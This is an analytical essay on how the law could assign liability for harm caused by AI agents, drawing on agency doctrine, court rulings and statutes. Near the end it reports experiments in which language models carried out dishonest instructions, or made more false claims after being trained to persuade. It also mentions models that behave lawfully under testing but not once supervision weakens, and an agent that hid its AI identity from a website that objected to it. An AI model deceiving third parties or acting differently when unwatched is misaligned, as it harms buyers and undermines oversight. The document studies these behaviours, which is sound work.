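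The law sometimes holds people liable without finding that anyone was careless. Jordi Weinstock, a Harvard law lecturer quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), suggests dog law as a model for AI agents that cause harm. An owner who knows that a dog is dangerous is generally liable if it bites someone, and courts do not ask whether the dog breached a duty. This model fits the pedestrian's claim quite well. It is less useful for Omar's claim, which concerns answers about a van's history, because dog law does not deal with statements.

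Courts or legislatures could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. O'Keefe calls this the "Fictive Approach". It gives an easy answer in the garage example, since a person who read the report and then unlocked the van would have been careless. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar rule in a Rhode Island bill, which would have made developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties. The rule covered conduct by the model that would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind had done it.

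O'Keefe sees three weaknesses in this approach. AI agents may soon do things that no human could, such as copying themselves, talking to hundreds of people at once and remembering everything they have read. Judges and juries would then struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The test also cannot apply to new laws written only for AI, because no human could break them. And respondeat superior would still require a real tort, so the law would have to extend the fiction to that rule too.

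### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to give AI agents actual legal duties by making them "legal actors". The law would recognise that an AI agent can take actions of its own, and would impose duties on it. The AI agent would not need any rights, so it would not be a legal person. The proposal is mainly meant to stop AI agents from breaking the law in high-stakes settings such as government, but it would also supply the missing tort.

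O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity can have duties without rights. Young children have many rights and few duties, so, they reason, something else could have duties and no rights. They note that the historical precedent for this is slavery, which they firmly reject as a model. They also wonder whether societies could keep withholding rights from AI agents once the agents became economically and socially important.

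One objection is that software is a tool, and people blame the stabber rather than the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. But a legislature could get the same result by requiring manufacturers to sell only knives that retract. They also want duties on developers and users, and they deny that duties on AI agents would excuse either group. That makes it harder to see what an outsider gains from a duty on the AI agent itself, apart from a solution to the logical problem in section 7.07.

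Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds better precedents. Spanish law recognises "entities without legal personality", including investment funds, which claimants can sue and regulators can fine. British unit trusts are similar. These examples show that legal duties do not require full personhood, but unlike an AI agent, these entities have a separate pool of money and human managers who answer for it.

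Even bodies that are legal persons have relied on human managers. Shruti Rajagopalan gives examples ranging from Roman associations and corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, in a paper abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). All of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the problem is enforcement.

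Hernandez Delgado's main criticism is that developers do not yet know how to make an AI agent obey the law reliably. A system may obey the law in tests but break it once supervision weakens. An agent might also follow the letter of the law while looking for ways around the law's purpose. These are serious problems for a plan that relies on designing agents to refuse illegal acts, but much less so for a rule that makes somebody pay compensation for an agent's breach, since that rule would matter most when the design had failed.

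By contrast, Arbel and co-authors (2026) would give AI-run entities rights as well. Their "A-corps" would be corporations owned by humans and run by AI systems, and could hold property, make contracts and go to court. An AI system needs resources to achieve its goals, so it would have a reason to avoid losing them in lawsuits, which answers the point that AI agents have nothing at stake. The proposal is also closer to existing law than it sounds. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, say that the law of several US states already lets AI systems operate limited liability companies without continuous human oversight.

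The plan depends on AI systems having fairly stable goals and responding to the threat of losing money. An injured pedestrian could also win in court and recover almost nothing if the A-corp's owners had the usual limited liability and kept its bank account nearly empty.

The hypothetical human test seems the best of these options for compensating outsiders. Its difficulty with superhuman abilities looks manageable. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves suggest asking what a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected to happen. If an AI agent negotiates with 300 buyers at once, a court can usually examine the one conversation in dispute. Laws written for AI can impose their duties on firms. But O'Keefe is right that applying the test to employers would change the law. A court would have to extend section 7.07 to conduct that is not literally a tort,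 by something that is not literally an employee, and some judges would leave that to the legislature.

### Objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the principle that people should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. In the garage example, this suggests that Dana should be liable for the software if she would have been liable for an employee.

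They would make people liable for an AI agent in three main situations: when it acts on their behalf, when they fail to train or supervise it with due care, and when they host a program that creates foreseeable risks for others. They think current AI agents lack human-like intentions, so they would avoid asking what the software meant to do. The law could instead presume that the software intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could hold the people who design and use the software to a standard of reasonable care, or to a higher standard where a human would face one.

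Legal standards that don't depend on a person's actual state of mind are common. In negligence cases, courts compare people with a reasonable person, and in contract cases they look at what a party's words would reasonably convey. When the law does require proof of somebody's actual state of mind, Ayres and Balkin think the best reason is usually to protect human freedom. For example, American law lets public figures sue for defamation only if the speaker knew that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because a stricter rule would discourage people from joining public debate. That reason doesn't apply to software, which has no freedom to protect and can't be deterred by fear.

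In Ayres and Balkin's main example, someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and it invents several. They would treat the model like a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers had taken reasonable care over training data, filters and testing. A user who published the list would also have to take reasonable steps to check it.

This does not fit easily with their starting principle. A carefully designed product can still make a mistake that would be negligent in a human. If the AI agent that ignored the garage's report was as good as any firm could reasonably have built, its designers would not be liable under the product test, and Dana might not be either. But Dana would have been liable if an employee had made the same mistake. To keep the principle, courts would have to judge the AI agent's act as well as the care people took in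 building and choosing it.

Desai and Riedl criticize Ayres and Balkin because they think that talk of software taking care or intending consequences encourages readers to attribute human capacities to it, although they accept that Ayres and Balkin ultimately put responsibility on people. Gervais and Nay make the opposite objection. They call the claim that AI lacks intentions "metaphysical denial" and say that the law finds intent without examining a mental state more often than the claim implies. Neither criticism seriously weakens Ayres and Balkin's argument, because they would ascribe intentions to software where a legal rule requires them, without claiming that the intentions are real.

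Gervais and Nay explain why this is less strange than it sounds. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, though corporations have no minds. Gervais and Nay would ask whether the law should treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and then attribute that conduct to a human principal.

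### Knowledge, intent and Omar's fraud claim

If the AI agent's statement about accidents counts as a warranty from Dana, Omar can claim on it without proving what anyone knew. But suppose the written contract excludes earlier statements, so he has to rely on fraud or negligent misrepresentation.

Dana told the AI agent about the collision and asked it not to mention it. When Omar asked, the AI agent said there had been no accidents. Dana did not know that the AI agent was denying the collision. If she knew and did not care that the AI agent often made things up, she may have committed fraud herself. Otherwise the case resembles *Armstrong v. Strain*, in which the English court refused to find dishonesty by combining an owner's knowledge with an agent's innocent statement.

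Omar could be in a better legal position if the law treated the AI agent as knowing about the collision. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that many mental states in law are about how something functions. An intention, for example, is largely a plan or disposition to bring about some result. If an AI agent keeps pressing a vulnerable person to send money to its user, it is hard to describe its behavior without saying that it intended to get the money.

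O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence for what an AI agent knew or expected. A court could treat the agent as knowing any information it was given during the task, and perhaps also information from its later training or repeated often in its original training data. The court could also consider the user's instructions and the developer's training methods. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might show that the agent expected a statement to mislead. But the authors are cautious about this evidence because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so the absence of incriminating reasoning would not prove the agent innocent.

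If the AI agent "knows" something, Dana might be treated as knowing it too, under a rule called imputation. DeMott warns that if software were a legal agent, its user would be treated as knowing every fact the software had that was material to its duties. According to Mik, this could extend to facts that the software had inferred or could reasonably have inferred. A company that let an AI agent search ten years of email might then be treated as knowing far more than any of its staff did. But DeMott also says imputation could simplify lawsuits and stop firms from benefiting from the opacity of their software. Mik replies that the rule was designed for human brains. What a model has learned is spread across a very large set of numbers called weights, which makes it hard to extract a particular fact.

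Much of this difficulty disappears if imputation covers only what the AI agent received or opened while doing the task. A log could show that Dana told the agent about the collision before it answered Omar, so nobody would have to examine the weights. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a similar existing rule that treats a corporation as having notice of what is in its own records. Imputing the training data as well would be absurd, because Dana would then be treated as knowing much of what is on the internet.

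The case is harder when the AI agent could have opened a document but didn't. Section 5.03 covers facts that an agent has "reason to know", and failing to read a file is less excusable for a program that can read a thousand files in a few minutes than for a broker. But if courts applied the standard that strictly, users would have a reason to keep documents from their AI agents, including documents that might have prevented a false statement.

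Legislatures could also drop the knowledge requirement. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could violate a rule against deceptive business practices just by making a harmful false statement, if a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. Omar could then win without having to show that software can know anything.

The choice affects how much Omar gets. If the law ascribes knowledge to the AI agent and holds Dana responsible, he has a fraud claim worth $3,500 in most American states. If her liability depends only on whether she took reasonable care, he has at best a negligent misrepresentation claim worth $2,500, and nothing if she was careful. Dana would owe the $3,500 if a human broker had told the same lie against her wishes, and Omar's loss is the same in both cases. That is a reason to hold her liable for fraud here too, although it is reasonable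 to hesitate before calling her a fraudster when she only wanted the AI agent to keep quiet.

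## Court rulings and statutes on automated systems

Few courts have heard cases like Omar's, and those courts have mostly avoided asking whether software can be an agent. They usually treat a program's actions as those of the company that runs it and apply ordinary contract or tort law. Agency law matters most in *Mobley v. Workday*, but the alleged agent there is a software company, not its software. Most of the statutes also put responsibility on a person or company.

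### False statements by a chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver after his grandmother died in Ontario. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid about C$1,640 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare six days after the first booking. Air Canada refused. Its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

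In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers considered the chatbot just part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. Air Canada's argument would probably have failed for a human employee too, since employers are generally liable for careless advice that staff give as part of their job.

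Moffatt won damages for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not say what a careful airline would have done differently. On this point, Rivers mostly rejected the airline's argument that Moffatt should have checked the other page. The finding is understandable because Air Canada had offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a stronger defence.

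British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded C$650.88 plus interest and fees. The decision carries little legal weight because the tribunal handles small claims, its decisions do not bind courts, and it decided this case on written submissions from an airline employee and a customer without a lawyer.

A regional court in Kiel, Germany, took a similar view in 2024. A business information website that used software to process official notices about companies had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The operator blamed the automated process, but the court held the operator directly responsible because the operator had chosen to publish information that way.

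The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled against a man whose chatbot had given him wrong information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that a program cannot itself make a binding promise, and that this promise did not express the company's intention. It also found that the company had taken reasonable care, partly by warning users about errors. The ruling can be reconciled with *Moffatt* because customers would expect Air Canada to have authorized its chatbot to answer questions about its own fares, whereas nobody could sensibly think that the Chinese company had decided to insure its users against wrong answers.

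Omar's position is closer to Moffatt's. He asked Dana's AI agent about Dana's van, and a court following Rivers would treat the answer as Dana's own. He would still have to show that she was careless or rely on a warranty.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The leading judgment on what a party "knows" when software makes its contracts comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2, a trading firm, traded through an automated program. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some of its systems, and the exchange nearly ran out of orders. Quoine's software then closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, and bought ether for them at the best price available. The sell offers came from B2C2's program, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate.

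Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms said that a filled order was "irreversible". According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a majority of four judges upheld the trial judge's decision that Quoine was liable.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. If the other party didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside if that party took unfair advantage. The defence was difficult to apply because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until after they had happened.

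The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) asked instead whether B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had written the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. Boonen had included the 10-bitcoin price partly to keep the software running when market data ran out and partly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. He had thought it unlikely that anybody would pay it. The court rejected the defence. It also considered the customers' mistake to be of the wrong kind, because they were wrong about how reliably the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

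The relevant period runs from when the program is written until the contract is made. A trader who discovers the other side's mistake during that period and leaves the program running can therefore lose the contract. A similar rule would help Omar prove fraud if Dana read her AI agent's denial on Tuesday and, without correcting it, let him buy the van on Friday.

If Dana never read the message, the test helps him much less. The court was dealing with deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so it could trace the trade to the person who had chosen the price. Nobody at an AI company chose the sentence "No, it has never been in an accident," and the programmer, whose knowledge the test examines, would usually have known nothing about the van.

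Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. This test seems better for AI agents because it does not require finding a person who had the relevant thought. The majority objected that both sides had agreed to be bound by their programs without a final chance to reject the trades. That objection is reasonable for professional traders, but less so for a person who asked an AI assistant to find a van.

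The Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in the Quoine case binds Singapore's lower courts and is only persuasive elsewhere. The court made little use of agency law. Mik and a co-author had suggested that if Quoine, the exchange, was not a party to the trades, it must have acted as its customers' agent. The court disagreed and compared the exchange to a messaging app. If two people make a contract by text message, the company that runs the app is not an agent for either of them.

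The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, now law in every state except New York, covers contracts formed by automated systems. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. An electronic agent and a human can also form one.

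Despite the name, this is not agency law. The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person using it, with no will of its own, although the drafters foresaw that later programs might act "autonomously, and not just automatically". Under Section 14, Dana cannot escape a sale just because she never saw the messages, but the terms of the contract are left to other law, including whether her AI agent's promise of a year's free repairs binds her. The federal statute on electronic signatures, which also applies in New York, is similarly limited. It protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

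Section 10 of the uniform act protects people who make a mistake when dealing with software. Suppose Omar means to offer $17,000 but types $71,000, and Dana's AI agent accepts at once. Omar can cancel if the system gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided that he tells Dana promptly, returns anything he has received and has not benefited from it. Dana has no such right if her AI agent makes the mistake.

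The UN Commission on International Trade Law addressed that situation in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses it for that purpose. Article 8 limits what the other party can rely on. If Dana could not reasonably have expected an action, and Omar knew or should have known that she did not expect it, he could not rely on it.

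Article 8 is quite close to apparent authority but doesn't require an agent, and it would probably lead to the same result on the free repairs. Apparent authority starts from what Dana led Omar to believe, while article 8 makes her responsible by default but gives her a way out. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

### A software company as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform. Every company rejected him, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

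His surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to. The federal statutes he relies on mostly regulate employers, and Workday would not have been his employer. But Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the statutes on age and disability have similar wording. If Workday is its customers' agent, the statutes apply to it directly.

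Mobley's use of agency law is unusual because he calls Workday an agent to hold Workday itself liable, whereas the pedestrian hit by Dana's van would call the broker an agent to hold Dana, the principal, liable. In an ordinary tort case, Mobley would not need to call Workday an agent, since under section 7.01 everyone is liable for their own torts, whether or not they are an agent.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024. In July she dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims in the next version but let the disparate-impact claims continue. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, and that the software was not just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". By contrast, she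 said, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be an agent if an employer used the program to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40.

Lin also observed that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating a function to an automated agent and delegating it to a live human. The alleged agent in this case, however, is the defendant, Workday, rather than its software. Workday is a corporation that can owe duties and pay damages, so the court doesn't have to address the problem of the missing tort.

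Judge Lin has not found that Workday discriminated, or even that it is an agent. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Workday can still contest any of those facts.

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) puts the number of potential members in the millions. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. This certification is preliminary too. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Workday can try to show, after the parties exchange evidence, that the applicants' situations are too different to handle together.

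The 2026 orders have mostly been about other issues. In January, Workday argued that the federal age statute lets employees but not job applicants claim disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed with Workday's position. Lin rejected the argument in a March order. She also dismissed one applicant's disability claim, which concerned cancer and asthma. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing explains that nothing in the complaint suggested the software could detect either condition, and concludes that the order as a whole did little.

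Lin had also dismissed the claims that people outside California brought under that state's law, but gave them a chance to add facts. They did, and in June she let those claims proceed because the applicants had sufficiently alleged that Workday took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal the question about job applicants to the Ninth Circuit before the case ends. If Workday eventually wins on that question, the federal age claim could fail without an appeals court deciding whether Workday is an agent.

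Chang offers the most developed defence of the agency theory. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley, but it withdrew its guidance on hiring software in January 2025. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2024 that courts must not defer to a federal agency's interpretation of a statute just because the statute is unclear. Chang argues that neither change matters, because Title VII does not define "agent". Under a 1992 Supreme Court decision, an undefined term in a federal statute normally keeps its settled common-law meaning if it has one. Chang concludes that courts should apply the definition in section 1.01 of the Restatement.

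That argument works, but it makes the control requirement harder to avoid. An employer that cannot see how Workday's software ranks people does not obviously control Workday. Chang replies that section 1.01 requires only a right of control, even if the principal rarely uses it, and that an agent can exercise professional judgement without the principal's supervision. Employers can cancel the contract, turn features off or change their settings, audit results and overrule individual rejections. The employer keeps the right of control but hands over the moment-to-moment decisions, an arrangement Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion".

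Some of these powers are weak evidence of agency, since anybody can cancel a contract with an electrician or reject bad work without making the electrician an agent. The power to change settings is better evidence because it resembles the right to give instructions during the work. Lin has not yet decided how much of that power customers have, which is a question of fact. Her reasoning relies more on delegation than on control, so she may be reading "agent" somewhat more broadly than the Restatement's definition.

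Chang distinguishes agents from mere suppliers by how much weight the vendor's output carries in the decision. A company whose software rejects people before any human sees their application is an agent, while a company that sells a searchable database of candidates is not. The publisher of a free model is not an agent of the employers who run it themselves, because they have delegated nothing to the publisher.

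Chang also places *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) outside the line. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, faced accusations of embezzlement. The journalist realised within about 90 minutes that this was wrong. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI on ordinary defamation grounds, including the lack of evidence that OpenAI was negligent. Chang argues that the journalist delegated no decision to OpenAI, having written the prompt and judged the answer.

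The difficult cases involve products that recommend candidates to a human recruiter. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendation. This test reflects how people use such tools, but it makes a vendor's legal status depend on its customers' habits. Workday could be an agent for a company whose recruiters approve every recommendation but not for another company that uses the same software and often rejects them. Lin has said that common evidence can show whether the system disadvantages older applicants, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations. It may be harder to prove with common evidence that Workday is each employer's agent.

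California regulations from October 2025 make the question easier under state law. They define an employer's agent as any person who acts on the employer's behalf to exercise a function that employers traditionally exercise, including through an automated decision system. The definition doesn't mention control. Chang overstates the independence of the regulations, Lin's orders and the latest complaint by counting them as "three independent drafters" reaching the same view. The regulators finished their text after Lin's first ruling, and the applicants' lawyers had good reason to write a complaint that matched it.

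In January 2026, a group of job applicants sued Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, under the federal and California statutes on credit and background reports. Those statutes regulate the companies that compile reports on people, so the applicants don't have to prove that Eightfold was anyone's agent.

### AI agents on other companies' websites

Unlike the other cases, Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity raises the question of whose act it is when a user, a developer and a program all contribute to it.

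Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, and the Assistant did not identify itself to Amazon as an AI agent. If it had, Amazon could easily have blocked it.

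In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The judge reasoned that Amazon's refusal counted even if its customers had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts.

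The Ninth Circuit lifted that order in August. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, held that the word refers to persons and that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court decided that the customer was the one using the tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's directly, and sending instructions to the Assistant did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers.

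This fits DeMott's view of software as an instrumentality of its user. But the facts could support the other answer nearly as well, since Perplexity's servers worked out each step. The Ninth Circuit had earlier held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. Smith distinguished that case partly because the court there had assumed without discussion that the company accessed Facebook.

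The hacking statute is mainly a criminal law, and this seems to have mattered more. Courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and Smith worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers accomplices. Neither reason applies to a pedestrian's claim for damages.

The ruling binds federal trial courts in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers, but it is deliberately narrow. It concerns one word in two statutes and a temporary order made early in the case. Smith left open whether different evidence might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant enough to enter Amazon's computers itself, and expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

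Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider a ruling, calling Perplexity's product "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then changed its approach. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and it accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message that unauthorised AI agents breach the conditions Amazon's customers agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant cannot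 see passwords.

Contract law suits Amazon's complaint better than hacking law does, but only the customers clearly agreed to Amazon's conditions. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would need to show that Perplexity also agreed to them or wrongfully led customers to break them.

The case also reverses the usual problem of the undisclosed principal. Amazon knows whose account is making the purchase but cannot see that an agent is placing the order, so Section 6.03, which deals with undisclosed principals, gives it little help.

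### Blaming the software

Other companies will probably argue, as Air Canada did, that their software acted alone. California passed AB 316 in 2025 to bar this defence. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute removes a defense but does not create a new claim. In the garage example, Dana could not defend herself by saying that the AI agent unlocked the van by itself. But the pedestrian would still have to prove that Dana was negligent or establish another ground for liability. Dana could reply that she had chosen a reputable product and had no reason to expect it to ignore a safety report.

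AB 316 expressly allows that kind of reply, since defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Courts will have to separate the defense that the AI acted autonomously, which the statute forbids, from the argument that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, which it permits. In many cases the two will differ only in emphasis. The statute probably matters most where liability doesn't depend on fault, and in cases like *Moffatt*, where the company's main argument was that someone other than the company had spoken.

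Utah has had a narrower rule since 2024. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Under agency law, agents must disclose whom they represent to avoid becoming parties to the contract. Until recently, the law didn't need a rule requiring agents to disclose whether they were human or software, because the other party could tell.

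Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, no later than the start of the first interaction. The requirement doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. It has been in force since August 2, 2026, and regulators can fine companies that breach it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

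The duty falls on the provider, which in Dana's case would normally be the company that supplies the AI agent. If she and Omar were in France, that company would have to make sure Omar knew he was writing to a program. Article 50 would not require the program to reveal that it was acting for Dana, and the article does not itself give Omar a claim for damages. If the AI agent disclosed that it was an AI but lied about the accident, he would still have to rely on contract or tort law.

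American law has no general equivalent. California's 2019 bot statute prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person about its artificial identity, but only if the user intends to deceive that person about the content of the conversation in order to influence a sale or a vote. A user who discloses the bot is not liable under the statute. Dana, who never thought about whether Omar would take the AI agent for a human, would not have violated it. Utah's rule is more practical for ordinary buyers because it requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers to say so if a consumer clearly asks.

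A false answer could also violate the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. If Dana ran a van dealership and its AI agent regularly and falsely denied that vehicles had been in accidents, the Commission could act without deciding what the software knew or whether it was an agent. Only the Commission can enforce the Act, so Omar could not sue under it, but many states have similar laws that let consumers sue.

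## Controlled tests of how AI agents treat third parties

If Dana's AI agent falsely tells Omar that the van has never been in an accident, Omar loses the same amount whatever the reason, but Dana's liability may depend on why the agent said it. She might have told it to lie. The agent might have denied the accident on its own to help get a good price. Or it might have confused the van's records with another vehicle's.

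If Dana ordered the lie, Omar has a straightforward fraud claim, because she knew the truth and a court doesn't have to decide what information the software had. If the AI agent lied unprompted, Dana may have been honest, so a fraud claim depends on whether a court will attribute the software's information to her. A claim for careless supervision is then more useful, particularly if published tests had already shown that the model lies when it bargains. A mix-up would not be fraud even if a human broker made it. Omar would need a warranty, or proof that somebody was careless in choosing the software or in letting it answer unchecked.

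It can be hard to tell afterwards which of these happened. Researchers can tell more easily than courts, because they write the agent's instructions and can record everything it reads and writes.

### Instructions to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people watch ten die rolls in private and report the results. Each report earned as many US cents as the number reported, so people could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest.

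Other participants handed the reporting to a program. About 75% were honest when they had to specify which number the program should report for each roll, about half when they chose sample data to train it, and about 15% when they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, produced almost the same results.

The 15% figure probably overstates the dishonesty, because any setting short of maximum accuracy counted as cheating. But the pattern is still a problem for people like Omar, because someone who turns a dial towards profit never writes down a lie. Similarly, Dana could tell her AI agent to get the best price it can, without telling it about the collision. Fraud covers people who don't care whether a statement is true, but Omar would have to prove that Dana didn't care, and her instruction would look innocent.

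In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, and 975 others acted as the human agents. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. But GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest requests, while human agents carried out 42%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a similar game about reporting income for tax, GPT-4 carried out 61% and human agents 26%. Both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time.

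The human agents could earn a bonus by following instructions, but most of those asked to cheat by a principal refused. The law lets agents refuse unlawful instructions, and third parties benefit when they do. A seller who wants to lie to buyers might have to try more than one broker. If software nearly always complies, buyers lose that protection even though the law hasn't changed.

Köbis and colleagues also tested ways of making the models refuse. The most effective was a prohibition on cheating in that task, placed in the user's prompt. This is little help to outsiders, since a user who wants to cheat will not add it.

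The experiment used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have replaced, so we can't infer from it how often current models would refuse. The stakes were also tiny. If thousands of dollars were involved, more people might cheat, or more might refuse to.

### Deception that nobody asked for

A firm can also encourage dishonesty by rewarding results. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales version, a model wrote competing pitches for electronics from Amazon's listings, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. The model then trained on the winning pitches. A second method also trained it to predict the customers' comments. In other versions, the models wrote campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

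The trained models usually won more often, and they usually made more false claims. The paper's headline figure for sales is a 14% relative rise in deceptive marketing, but the absolute rise was small. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, which would mean about 3,200 more misleading pitches for a firm that sends a million. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

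It is less clear that the false claims persuaded people. After training, one version of Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often but sold almost no better. The use of simulated customers seems to be a smaller problem than one might expect, because El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the false claims were the reason.

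These models were instructed to stay truthful. A firm that trains a sales agent this way resembles an employer that pays staff only by commission and tells them to be honest. The employer may not intend fraud, but a court could reasonably expect it to check what staff tell customers.

Andon Labs' more recent *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending machine business and scores a model on its final bank balance. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and deals with complaints. In a second version, Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

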